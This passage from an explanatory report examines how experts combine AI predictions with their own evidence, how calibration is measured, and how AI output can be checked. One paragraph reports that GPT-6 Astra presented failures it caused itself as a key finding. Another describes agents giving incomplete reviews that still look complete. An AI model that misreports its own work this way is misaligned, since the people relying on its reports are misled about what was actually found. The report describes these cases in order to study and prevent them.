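Someone who combined independent evidence correctly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. For the radiologists, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. An AI prediction with a likelihood ratio of 4 therefore moved them only as much as a ratio of 1.4 should have.

Underweighting alone cannot explain the harm, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer. The equation fitted best with the added assumption that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, a mistake that can move someone away from the right answer.

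Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist studies an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 60%, then sees that the AI's estimate is 30%. She should probably lower her estimate, because the AI's lower figure comes from the same X-ray she has already read. If she treats it as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate instead, because 30% is above the base rate and so, taken alone, is evidence of disease. In the experiment, AI predictions between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' estimates on average, when correct updating would have lowered them.

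The exact values of *b* and *d* deserve some caution because this type of equation predicted people's responses to AI less well than two alternatives in Kovach and colleagues' experiment on guessing ages. It cannot explain why people who were nearly certain changed their views most when the AI contradicted them. Their participants were not radiologists, though, and saw a verdict instead of a probability. The finding that AI predictions did not help the radiologists on average does not depend on the equation.

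Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should handle each case, allowing for the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was either a radiologist without the AI or the AI alone. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with the AI. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported that Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experimenters, and the physician Eric Topol had called for a clear separation of roles between radiologists and AI.

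An AI's prediction may also make experts worse at using what only they know. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines this in radiologists who assessed chest X-rays with varying access to AI predictions and clinical history. Without the AI, the history helped most in the cases where it was most valuable. When radiologists saw the AI's prediction, the pattern reversed, and judgements got worse in those cases. Relying somewhat less on the history is rational when another good source is available, but doing so correctly would not make judgements worse.

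### Danish physicians and a familiar test

In radiology, researchers have to estimate how informative the AI's prediction is and how far it overlaps with the expert's reading. *AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by using invented patients and fixing the accuracy of the evidence. In the study, 372 Danish primary care physicians each assessed six patients. For each patient, they read a description, estimated the probability of a urinary tract infection, saw a positive or negative result and estimated the probability again.

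The researchers told about half the physicians that the result came from a dipstick, a quick, routine urine test. They told the others that it came from an AI tool that analysed the patient's medical records and the dipstick result. Both the dipstick and the AI tool had a sensitivity of 80% (the share of infected patients who test positive) and a specificity of 60% (the share of uninfected patients who test negative).

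In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 50 are infected. Forty of the infected patients and 20 of the uninfected ones test positive, so 40 of the 60 patients who test positive are infected, or 67%. Of the 40 patients who test negative, 10 are infected, or 25%. A physician who starts with an estimate of 50% should therefore raise it by 17 points after a positive result but lower it by 25 after a negative one, because the negative result is stronger evidence.

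Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 points after a dipstick result and by 41% less after an AI result, although the two were equally accurate and the source should have made no difference. About a third of the AI group barely changed their estimates for most of their patients, compared with 7% of the dipstick group. Physicians who ignored the AI were more likely to say that they distrusted it or could not see how it worked. Those who used it were more likely to mention that it drew on data they did not have.

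The physicians also missed the difference in strength between positive and negative AI results. These are the estimates that the researchers' fitted equations imply for a physician who starts at 50%:

| Source of the estimate | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
| Physicians with the dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| Physicians with the AI | 65% | 35% |

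Physicians revised their estimates roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes when they saw the dipstick result, but the AI's result moved their estimates by 15 points whether it was positive or negative. Even those who did use the AI responded too weakly to its negative results. Huang and colleagues think this is because physicians are trained to see this dipstick test as better at ruling an infection out than at confirming one. They had no such rule of thumb for the AI, and being told its sensitivity and specificity was not enough to make up for that.

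This affected treatment. Among physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics, 40% changed their minds after a negative dipstick result, but the share was about 15 percentage points lower after a negative AI result. Final prescriptions after a negative result were 31% higher with the AI, though this difference could be due to chance.

To test for correlation neglect, Huang and colleagues then showed the physicians both results for three more patients, all with mild symptoms. The two results always agreed. The researchers told some physicians that the AI had already used the dipstick result and others that it had not. For those who had started with the dipstick, the AI was now more accurate. Two independent positive results should have raised their estimates from 50% to 86%, but only to 75% if the AI had already used the dipstick result. But physicians changed their estimates by about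 21 points on average whether or not the results overlapped.

The double counting led to extra prescriptions. When physicians saw a positive AI result alone, they prescribed antibiotics in 8.5% of cases. When they also saw a positive dipstick result that the AI had already used, the rate roughly doubled. This comparison rests on only 130 decisions, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Negative results could not have lowered the rate much, because so few of these low-risk patients were getting antibiotics anyway.

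The physicians were using an unfamiliar tool on invented patients, and practice with feedback might improve their judgement. Huang and colleagues cite early evidence that radiologists reject AI advice less often as they gain experience with it, but still reject some of it.

### One combined signal, or a model confined to what the expert lacks

The Danish physicians double-counted the dipstick even after the researchers told them about the overlap, so a warning on the screen is unlikely to solve the problem. Giving each case to either the expert or the model would avoid double-counting, but would lose what the other could have added. Huang and colleagues discuss two designs that use both.

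One design puts the overlapping evidence into the model and shows the expert only the combined result. A physician would see the AI's assessment but not the dipstick result, and the purchasing director would see a risk score based partly on the press article but would not see the article. The director would then not have to work out how much the article had already contributed to the score.

Hiding evidence from experts reduces transparency. If the model has misread the article, a director who never sees it is unlikely to notice. Experts may also resist. More than 75% of the Danish physicians thought it important to see the dipstick result separately, although fewer than 30% believed they could interpret it better than the AI. Hiding evidence also works only if the expert cannot find it elsewhere, because an analyst who has already read the article will still take it into account.

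The other design gives the model only evidence that the expert lacks. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI systems "to predict what humans miss". If the manufacturer removed the news data from its risk model, the high score's ratio would fall from 4 to 2. If the analyst had not used the article either, the director could then multiply the ratios 3, 2 and 2 and reach the correct 57%.

Such a model is less useful on its own, for example when the analyst is away. To build one, developers need records of what experts concluded without the model, and experts differ in what they miss. Some evidence can also go unused. If the developers leave out the news because analysts read it, nobody takes an article into account when the analyst is too busy to read it. Huang and colleagues add that experts would need clear explanations and training to use such a model. Experts would also have to give its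 output enough weight, which the radiologists did not.

The second design is probably more practical for the manufacturer, which cannot stop its analyst from reading the news. It could make the gaps less likely by giving her a list of what the model leaves out and asking her to confirm that she has checked each item.

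## Whether stated confidence can be trusted

The manufacturer has to know what the numbers from its analyst and its risk model mean, however it divides the evidence between them. If the model gives a supplier a 55% chance of bankruptcy, the purchasing director can trust that figure only if about 55 of every 100 suppliers with that score go bankrupt. Calibration is this match between stated confidence and how often the prediction is right. The same test applies when an analyst calls a bankruptcy 80% likely or a language model gives an answer with a stated confidence of 90%.

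### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A calibrated source can still be useless, because calibration differs from accuracy and discrimination. Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that turn out right. Discrimination is the ability to rank risky cases above safe ones. Researchers usually measure it by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen supplier that failed had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one that survived, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

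To measure calibration, an auditor sorts the predictions into groups with similar stated probabilities and compares each group's average with what happened:

expected calibration error = sum over the groups of (share of cases in the group × gap between stated and observed frequency)

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both calibration and discrimination. The outcome is 1 if the supplier fails and 0 if it survives, and lower scores are better:

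Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The table compares three invented models that score the same 1,000 suppliers, of which 100 go bankrupt. Model A gives every supplier the base rate, a 10% probability of bankruptcy. Models B and C flag the same 100 suppliers as risky. Of those, 55 go bankrupt, as do 45 of the other 900. To calculate accuracy, the table counts any probability above 50% as a prediction of bankruptcy.

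| Model | Stated chance of bankruptcy | Accuracy | AUC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% for all | 90% | 0.50 | 0 points | 0.090 |
| B | 55% for 100 suppliers, 5% for 900 | 91% | 0.75 | 0 points | 0.068 |
| C | 90% for 100 suppliers, 30% for 900 | 91% | 0.75 | 26 points | 0.136 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated but cannot help the director choose between suppliers. Its 90% accuracy looks impressive only because most suppliers survive. Model C ranks suppliers as well as Model B does, but anyone who took its numbers literally would expect 360 bankruptcies instead of 100.

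Model C has the worst Brier score of the three, but it would be a better purchase than Model A. Once the manufacturer has enough records to see that suppliers scored "90%" by C fail 55% of the time and those scored "30%" fail 5% of the time, it can relabel the scores, which turns C into Model B. Relabelling cannot make Model A distinguish between suppliers. The high score also has a likelihood ratio of 11 in both B and C, meaning that a supplier that fails is 11 times as likely to get it as one that survives.

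The expected calibration error can miss opposite errors because they cancel out. If a model overstates the risk for small suppliers and understates it for large ones, a group that mixes the two may show no gap between predicted and actual risk.

### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose a language model gives a confidence of 90% on 200 answers, and 156 of them, or 78%, turn out to be right. Chance alone might explain some of the 12-point gap. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion is

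margin = 1.96 × √(share right × share wrong ÷ number of cases)

which here comes to about 6 points. The true rate is probably between 72% and 84%, so the model is overconfident. Its Brier score on these answers is 0.186, against 0.172 if it had stated 78% every time. That difference looks trivial, so an organisation that tracks only the Brier score could easily miss a serious case of overconfidence.

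With 20 cases and the same share of right answers, the margin of error would be about 18 points. The true rate could then be anywhere from 60% to 96%, so the auditor could not rule out that the model's stated confidence of 90% was accurate. Reducing the margin to 12 points would take about 46 cases. A manufacturer that has five such cases a year would need about nine years to collect them, and the developer would have replaced the model long before then.

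Most organisations cannot directly check whether stated confidence about rare decisions is reliable. They can test confidence on questions that come up more often, as with Cooke's calibration questions, but a model that is well calibrated when predicting late invoices may not be when predicting bankruptcies.

### When the record of outcomes misleads

Even a large audit only shows how well a model's probabilities matched outcomes under the conditions at the time. If a credit squeeze doubles every supplier's odds of failure, about 71% of the suppliers that Model B rates at 55% will fail, as will about 10% of those it rates at 5%. Model B's AUC will drop only from 0.75 to 0.71, so a manufacturer that monitors only the ranking might not notice that the probabilities have become too low.

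Many organisations also see outcomes only for the option they chose. Imagine that 100 loan applicants all have a 20% risk score, and 20 of them would default. The bank's loan officers, who have met the applicants, refuse 40, including 14 of the 20 who would default. Of the 60 who get loans, 6 default, which is 10%. In the bank's records, the score therefore looks twice as high as it should be, although it was right for the applicants as a whole. If the bank lowered the score to 10% and then stopped using loan officers, its default rate would be twice what it expected.

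A bank can find out whether the applicants it normally refuses would repay by lending to a small random sample of them, but it has to bear the losses. Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues faced the same problem with bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), because only defendants whom a judge releases can miss a court date. They relied on the fact that some judges release many more defendants than others. This works when courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, but few companies assign their decisions that way.

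The manufacturer does learn whether a supplier went bankrupt, but its own decision may have changed the outcome. It can cause a bankruptcy by taking its business away, or prevent one by helping the supplier. If the director pays suppliers with high risk scores early and this halves their failure rate, only about 28 of every 100 suppliers given a 55% chance of failure will fail. The better the manufacturer responds to warnings, the more of them look like false alarms. It can at least record what it did after each score, so that a later auditor doesn't treat a supplier's rescue as evidence of a bad prediction.

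### The confidence that language models state

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in several ways. When the model answers a multiple-choice question, it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the probability of the letter B can serve as its confidence in answer B. Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines the easiest method, which is to have the model write a confidence score after its answer. A purchasing director who uses an ordinary chatbot will probably see only this written score.

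Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word, tends to produce good calibration, because a model that gives a word a 70% probability does best if that word comes next 70% of the time. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that the later training, which makes the model's answers more useful, significantly worsens calibration. In a well-known example from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the model's expected calibration error on a set of exam questions rose from 0.7 percentage points after pretraining to 7.4 after the further training.

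Part of the cause is reward models, programs that grade a model's answers in place of human raters during this later training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites 2025 research that found reward models often give confident answers higher grades, whether or not the answers are right. A language model trained on those grades learns to give confident answers.

Asking a model to write a confidence score helps somewhat. The same paper cites findings that, after the training that follows pretraining, written scores are better calibrated than the model's underlying probabilities. But they still tend to be too high, possibly because models imitate how people write about their own certainty. *DiCal* (2026) also describes overconfidence as a frequent result of this training.

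However, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points to studies that found underconfidence as well as overconfidence, so an organisation cannot simply subtract ten points from a model's stated confidence. The paper also notes that training can change a model's stated confidence even while its performance improves, so last year's audit might not apply to a new version.

A model's internal activity may be a better guide to its reliability than its written confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer is right can be read from this activity. The pattern that carries this estimate is almost completely separate from the one that carries the written confidence. The paper also presents a method that reads the internal estimate and shifts the written score to match it, which greatly reduced the calibration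 error. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial chatbot don't have.

Developers can also train models directly for calibration. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that rewarded justified confidence and penalised confident errors. Afterwards, most of the model's wrong answers came with low confidence, and its reasoning was no less accurate. However, it also became less confident in its correct answers. If the manufacturer sent every low-confidence answer to its analyst, she would catch more errors but would also spend time checking correct answers.

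This kind of training can only reward confidence levels that the model produces. If the model writes 95% after nearly every answer, there are few lower scores to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* addresses this by first training the model on examples that change its usual range of confidence.

It also matters when a model is asked how confident it is. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence stated before this reasoning as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question at all, and confidence stated afterwards as an estimate of whether that particular answer is right. The director could use the first to decide whether to give a question to the model or the analyst, and the second to decide whether the answer needs checking.

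Most of these methods need questions with known answers. A model could learn to state its confidence accurately on exam questions and still overstate it on questions about a supplier's finances, where the facts are incomplete and nobody will know the answer for a year.

### How experts compare

Experts are often badly calibrated, as the low scores in Colson and Cooke's review of expert panels showed. Language models also did poorly when Lorenz and Fritz asked them for plausible ranges. The two results come from different questions and measures, so they cannot show whether people or models are better calibrated.

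Some experts state their confidence accurately. In 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler showed that US weather forecasters' probabilities of rain closely matched how often it rained. But in 1981 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead reported that physicians greatly overestimated the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia. Forecasters state a probability every day and learn by the next day whether it rained, whereas physicians may never find out what was wrong with a patient who doesn't come back. The physicians also had a reason to lean towards pneumonia, because missing a case is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

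The manufacturer's analyst is in a worse position than the physicians because she has seen only a handful of bankruptcies, each months after her judgement. A model can answer a thousand test questions in an afternoon, which an analyst can't do, so the organisation will usually know much more about the model's calibration than about hers.

### Test results from somewhere else

Good results in one place may not carry over to another. Epic Systems, a US company whose software holds many hospitals' patient records, reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital, they found an AUC of 0.63 and poor calibration (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

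The data covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Alerts were about twice as likely in stays with sepsis as in stays without it (33% against 17%, a likelihood ratio of about 2), so an alert raised the probability of sepsis from 7% to only 12%.

In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Two years later, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Fahad Kamran and colleagues analysed the model's predictions in Michigan records from before the overhaul. When they left out predictions made after doctors had already shown that they suspected sepsis, for example by ordering a blood culture, the model did about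 as well as chance. Much of its apparent skill had come from the doctors' own suspicions, recorded in the data through their orders. A doctor who treated an alert as new evidence would often have been counting her own or her colleagues' judgement twice.

The gap between public and local results can be harder to predict with language models, because customers use the same model for so many kinds of work. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many public test results into one number. Epoch's Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on that index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167.

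Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders use a checklist of what they would expect from an employee, and a model's score is the share of items its work meets. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. In this case, models with similar index scores did equally well at the real work.

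Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 reached 174 on the index, roughly tied with GPT-6.2 Astra. But Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's tasks, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Neither met the standard for an employee on any task. Anyone choosing between them by the index would have had no reason to expect a 17-point difference.

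The exact size of that gap is uncertain because the first round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and with so few, one or two unusual results can shift an average by several points. Epoch's work also differs from a manufacturer's, and Epoch's results support running a local trial more strongly than they support buying Fable.

Other tests of professional work give different rankings again. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared new models on 206 tasks from fields such as finance, law and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they judged it bad at software engineering. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* test has 50 tax assignments and counts an attempt as a pass only if it meets 95% of the checklist. Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra 4.8%, whereas the two tied at 65% on Epoch's work. The *DAYJOB*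 figures are much lower partly because of the pass mark, since a tax return that is two thirds right fails. A manufacturer should decide whether it can use partly correct work before choosing which kind of score to look at.

Public tests differ from office work partly because their designers need to run them quickly and often. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that this limits the tests to clean tasks with definite answers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, similarly find that the tasks in three tests built to resemble paid work are well defined and largely self-contained. They expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, so a high score is still some evidence in a model's favour, but a supplier review may depend on an email that the model wasn't given.

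Epoch's trial also shows that a model can be overconfident without putting a number on its confidence. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. According to Hong and colleagues, it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the report would have seen no sign of doubt about that finding.

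The manufacturer could run a similar trial on suppliers it has already reviewed, giving the model only documents from before the outcome and asking for a probability each time. It would need to choose obscure suppliers or recent cases, because the model's training data is unlikely to include their outcomes.

### Equally good models that disagree about the same applicant

Calibration describes a model's predictions as a group, so two well-calibrated models can give the same supplier very different scores. For example, one model might score every supplier at 10% while another scores some of them at 55%. Someone who sees only one score can't tell that an equally well-calibrated model might have given a different one.

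The admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues tested whether such differences affect experts' decisions. The researchers trained one model on one year of past applications and the other on two. Each model predicted the chance of admission, which officers saw as a score from 1 to 10. The models' scores differed by about 1.5 points on average, and differed most for applicants in the middle of the range.

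Of the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, about 4.4% were admitted when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.4 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The data rule out an effect much larger than one point. They don't rule out a one-point effect, which would be small in absolute terms but would matter to applicants because it is a quarter of their chance of admission.

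Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have relied on it in general while ignoring small differences. Lee and colleagues note that their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Applicants with higher scores got in more often, but that would happen even if no officer looked at the scores, because strong applications both impress officers and get high scores from models.

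The models learned to predict the university's past decisions, so good calibration means that they matched what officers had done, not that the officers had chosen the right students. A supplier model trained on the manufacturer's past renewal decisions would have the same limitation.

The experiment also cannot show how experts respond when they know a score is uncertain, because officers saw only one number, with no range or second score. To find out, the manufacturer could show some analysts a single risk score and others the scores from two equally accurate models, then compare how far each group changed its first estimate.

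## Checking a model's output before acting on it

A calibration record shows how often a model is right, but the purchasing director has to act on one output. Suppose a language model has written a memo about the supplier, citing the supplier's accounts and a court record. According to the memo, the supplier's debt rose 45% last year, from $40 million to $58 million, and a creditor has taken the company to court.

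Verification means testing an output against evidence from outside the system that produced it. Suppose an AI-written memo mentions a lawsuit and $58 million in the company's accounts. The director can verify the $58 million by opening the accounts and finding it there. Reading the memo and deciding that it makes sense is only a plausibility review, because an invented lawsuit can sound as reasonable as a real one.

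Asking the same model whether it is sure doesn't count as a check either. Its second answer draws on the same training as the first, so it may repeat any mistake. If the answers differ, the director still doesn't know which is right.

Validation tests a system using outside evidence before anyone relies on it, but it measures average performance. Even if 98% of a model's figures were right in a trial, the figure being checked may still be wrong.

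### How independent a check is

If a check can go wrong for the same reason as the model, agreement between them proves little, just as two sources that rely on the same press article count as only one piece of evidence. The table lists five checks on the memo, from most to least independent.

| Check | What the manufacturer would do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculation | Divide 58 by 40 to confirm the 45% rise | Both figures may be wrong |
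| Tracing a citation | Open the accounts and the court record | The accounts may be out of date |
| A second source | Look for the lawsuit in a newspaper | The newspaper may have copied someone else's mistake |
| A second expert | Ask another analyst to assess the supplier | She may have read the same article, or the memo itself |
| A second model | Put the question to another developer's model | It probably learned from much of the same text |

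The order is only a rule of thumb. An analyst who calls the supplier's other customers provides better evidence than a newspaper report that repeats a rumour. The most independent check also isn't always the most useful, since the arithmetic can be correct even if the model invented both figures. Neither recalculation nor tracing can show whether the supplier will go bankrupt. For that, the director needs a second judgement, preferably from an analyst who forms her view before she sees the memo.

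Second models find errors, but they miss many. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which six AI models reviewed material with planted defects. Working alone, the models reported 49.9% of the defects. When the researchers made them share the work with subagents, further AI agents that each take part of the job, they covered more of the material and reported 69.6%. Incomplete reviews were still misleading, however. If a second model finds nothing wrong with the memo, it may not have read the page with the mistake.

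### When a check is worth its cost

No organisation can check everything. A check pays when

chance of a consequential error × chance that the check finds it × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose a manufacturer uses a model to write memos, and 2% of them contain an error that would lead to the wrong decision. A wrong decision costs $50,000, and an analyst charges $400 to check a memo. If she finds 60% of the errors, her check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $600, so the manufacturer should pay for it. If she finds only 30%, it saves $300, and the manufacturer loses an average of $100 per check.

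With these figures, the check breaks even at a detection rate of 40%. Few organisations know their reviewers' detection rate, but they could measure it by planting errors in some memos and counting how many the reviewers find.

People checking an AI's output may catch fewer errors than organisations expect. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) had 36 people each work on six tasks with an AI agent. Two of the six tasks contained a silent defect, meaning one with no obvious symptoms. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a detection rate for one kind of error may not apply to another kind. People who often delegated long tasks to AI did no better than those who rarely did.

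A cheap check can bring a larger net gain than a thorough one. If opening the cited accounts costs $20 and reveals 30% of the errors, the manufacturer gains $280, compared with $200 from the analyst's full check. Doing the cheap check first also makes the full check less valuable. About 1.4% of memos still contain errors after it, and if the analyst finds 60% of those, her check is worth $420, barely more than it costs. If she would have found every error that the accounts revealed, her check adds only $300 and the manufacturer should skip it.

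The rule leaves out the cost of false alarms, which adds up when a check often rejects good memos. It also holds only if the result arrives in time, because finding an invented lawsuit after the contract has lapsed saves nothing.

### Why rarer errors can make reviewers less attentive

If a better model cut the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, the analyst's check would be worth only $150, and the manufacturer could sensibly drop it because it costs $400. If a wrong decision would cost $500,000, the check would be worth $1,500 and the manufacturer would still want it. But the analyst would have less reason to do it well, because she makes the effort and her employer bears most of the loss. On average she would find one error in every 333 memos, and if she approved them all unread she would still be right 99.5% of the time.

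Attention can also fade without any such calculation. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target object, much as baggage screeners do. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

A more accurate model can therefore leave an organisation with more undetected errors. If 2% of memos contain an error and the analyst catches 60% of them, 0.8% of memos reach the director with an undetected error. If the error rate halves to 1% but the analyst catches only 10%, that figure rises to 0.9%. Airports counter this drop in detection by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' monitors. Organisations could similarly plant errors in memos so that the analyst encounters them more often.

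### Explanations as an aid to checking

Another way to keep people checking an AI's output is to make checking easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. Some participants saw only the exit the AI suggested, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could spot the mistake.

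The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, where finding the exit unaided was hard, it reduced over-reliance, meaning participants accepted fewer wrong answers. Written directions for the same route took more effort to follow and did not help. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more money for a right answer.

Earlier experiments mostly found that explanations don't reduce over-reliance on AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested this was because checking the explanations took about as much effort as doing the task. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) likewise argues that, for a single decision, whether an explanation lets the user check the answer matters more than whether it faithfully describes how the model reached it.

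Mistakes in a language model's explanation may be harder to spot than a route that goes through a wall. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large later experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources and contradictions both make an answer easier to check, so the result fits the maze studies.

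Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could not easily check an AI's answers. They asked high-school graduates to judge its answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and five groups each saw something different alongside them. The percentages for wrong answers are calculated from the accuracy rates in the paper.

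| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the model's full reasoning raised people's acceptance of right answers far more than of wrong ones. These people judged 60% of answers correctly, the same share as those who saw arguments on both sides. The figures therefore don't fully support the paper's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance. Still, if accepting a wrong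 answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, asking the model for arguments on both sides looks like the better choice.

Buying a more accurate model may not make its reasoning easier to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites research that found no correlation between accuracy and ease of checking.

### Professionals who checked a data-science agent

Professionals can miss serious errors even in work they supervised themselves. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) reports on 20 professionals at a large technology company who used an AI agent on a data-science task from a real hiring process. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions stated that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute for that information.

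Working on its own, the agent made a mistake called label leakage. In the supplier case, the manufacturer has no record of which suppliers failed, so the agent would label those with high debts as failures. It would then predict "failure" from the same debts and report an accuracy above 90%. That figure would be no evidence that the agent can predict a bankruptcy, because it measures only how well the agent recovers its own rule.

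Of the 15 participants who got as far as training a model, 11 produced one with this leak. None of the 11 noticed, although the study counted four of them as experts. One participant had AI agents criticise each other's work, and another asked the agent whether it had met all the requirements. Both completed the whole task without finding the leak. Two participants who tried to read the agent's output closely also scored low for validity. The AI tool that helped Ma and colleagues grade the work sometimes missed the leak too, and the human graders had to correct the tool's assessments.

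Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but understood less of their work. Those who could answer most questions about their work had completed an average of 30% of the task, compared with 76% for the others. Ma and colleagues also report that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence is weak. Participants who understood their work better scored 62% for validity and the others 51%, a gap that could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

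In a separate exercise without AI, the participants looked for errors in a finished analysis. Most caught the mistakes that were plain from the text. For example, 70% objected that the analysis left out everyone who didn't use the software it was about. But nobody noticed that the text explained what a negative correlation would mean even though the correlation was practically zero. Catching that required comparing the text with the numbers, which is the step that separates verification from a plausibility review.

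In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues propose checks that need less expertise. The user alters the data and sees whether the agent can still tell a real pattern from noise. The manufacturer could replace its suppliers' debts with random numbers and run the analysis again. If the agent still reported 90% accuracy, the director would know not to trust the original figure.

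### Showing the choices that an agent made unasked

An output can be free of errors and still depend on a choice the user would not have made. For example, an agent that counts how many suppliers pay late has to set whether "late" means 10 days or 60, and it may well do so without the user's input.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, tested whether it helps to show people alternative analyses. They recruited 48 people who knew some statistics but were not expert analysts. For each of two questions, participants gave an estimate, looked at what they believed was an AI's analysis of the data, and gave a new estimate. For one question they saw a single analysis, which the researchers had picked because its result was the highest or lowest of nine defensible ones. For the other they saw three or all nine analyses, with the choices behind each.

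Seeing the alternatives reduced the weight participants gave to an extreme result by 0.28 on the weight-of-advice scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Their final estimates were also closer to the middle of the nine results. Few would have thought of the alternatives themselves, since only six of the 48 named a specific different choice when the researchers asked what they would try next.

Participants spent an average of 138 seconds longer on the display with several analyses and found it more demanding. At $100 an hour, the extra time costs about $4. By the cost rule, with a 2% error rate and a $50,000 loss, the display would pay for itself if it raised the detection rate by half a percentage point. A bigger drawback is that users can pick whichever analysis suits them, and one participant chose the one that best matched an existing belief. The data were insufficient to determine whether nine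 analyses worked better than three.

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) built Sidecar, a panel beside an agent's chat that lists the agent's decisions while it is still working and suggests ideas to explore. Sixteen people used an agent to build web applications or make videos, once with the panel and once without. On seven-point scales, their median rating for considering new alternatives was 6 with the panel and 4 without it, but their rating for mental demand was also higher with the panel, at 5 compared with 2.5.

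In a study by Pu and colleagues, six participants noticed an unwanted choice before the agent had finished, when it was still easy to change. But many paid more attention to the panel than to the agent's code, and one designer did not find information about algorithms useful. The researchers did not measure whether the finished work was better.

Such displays help a reviewer decide what to check, but they can't replace verification. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took their nine analyses from a set that people had prepared. In everyday use, an AI would have to compile the list, and it might leave out the choice that matters.

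### Invented references in a Deloitte report

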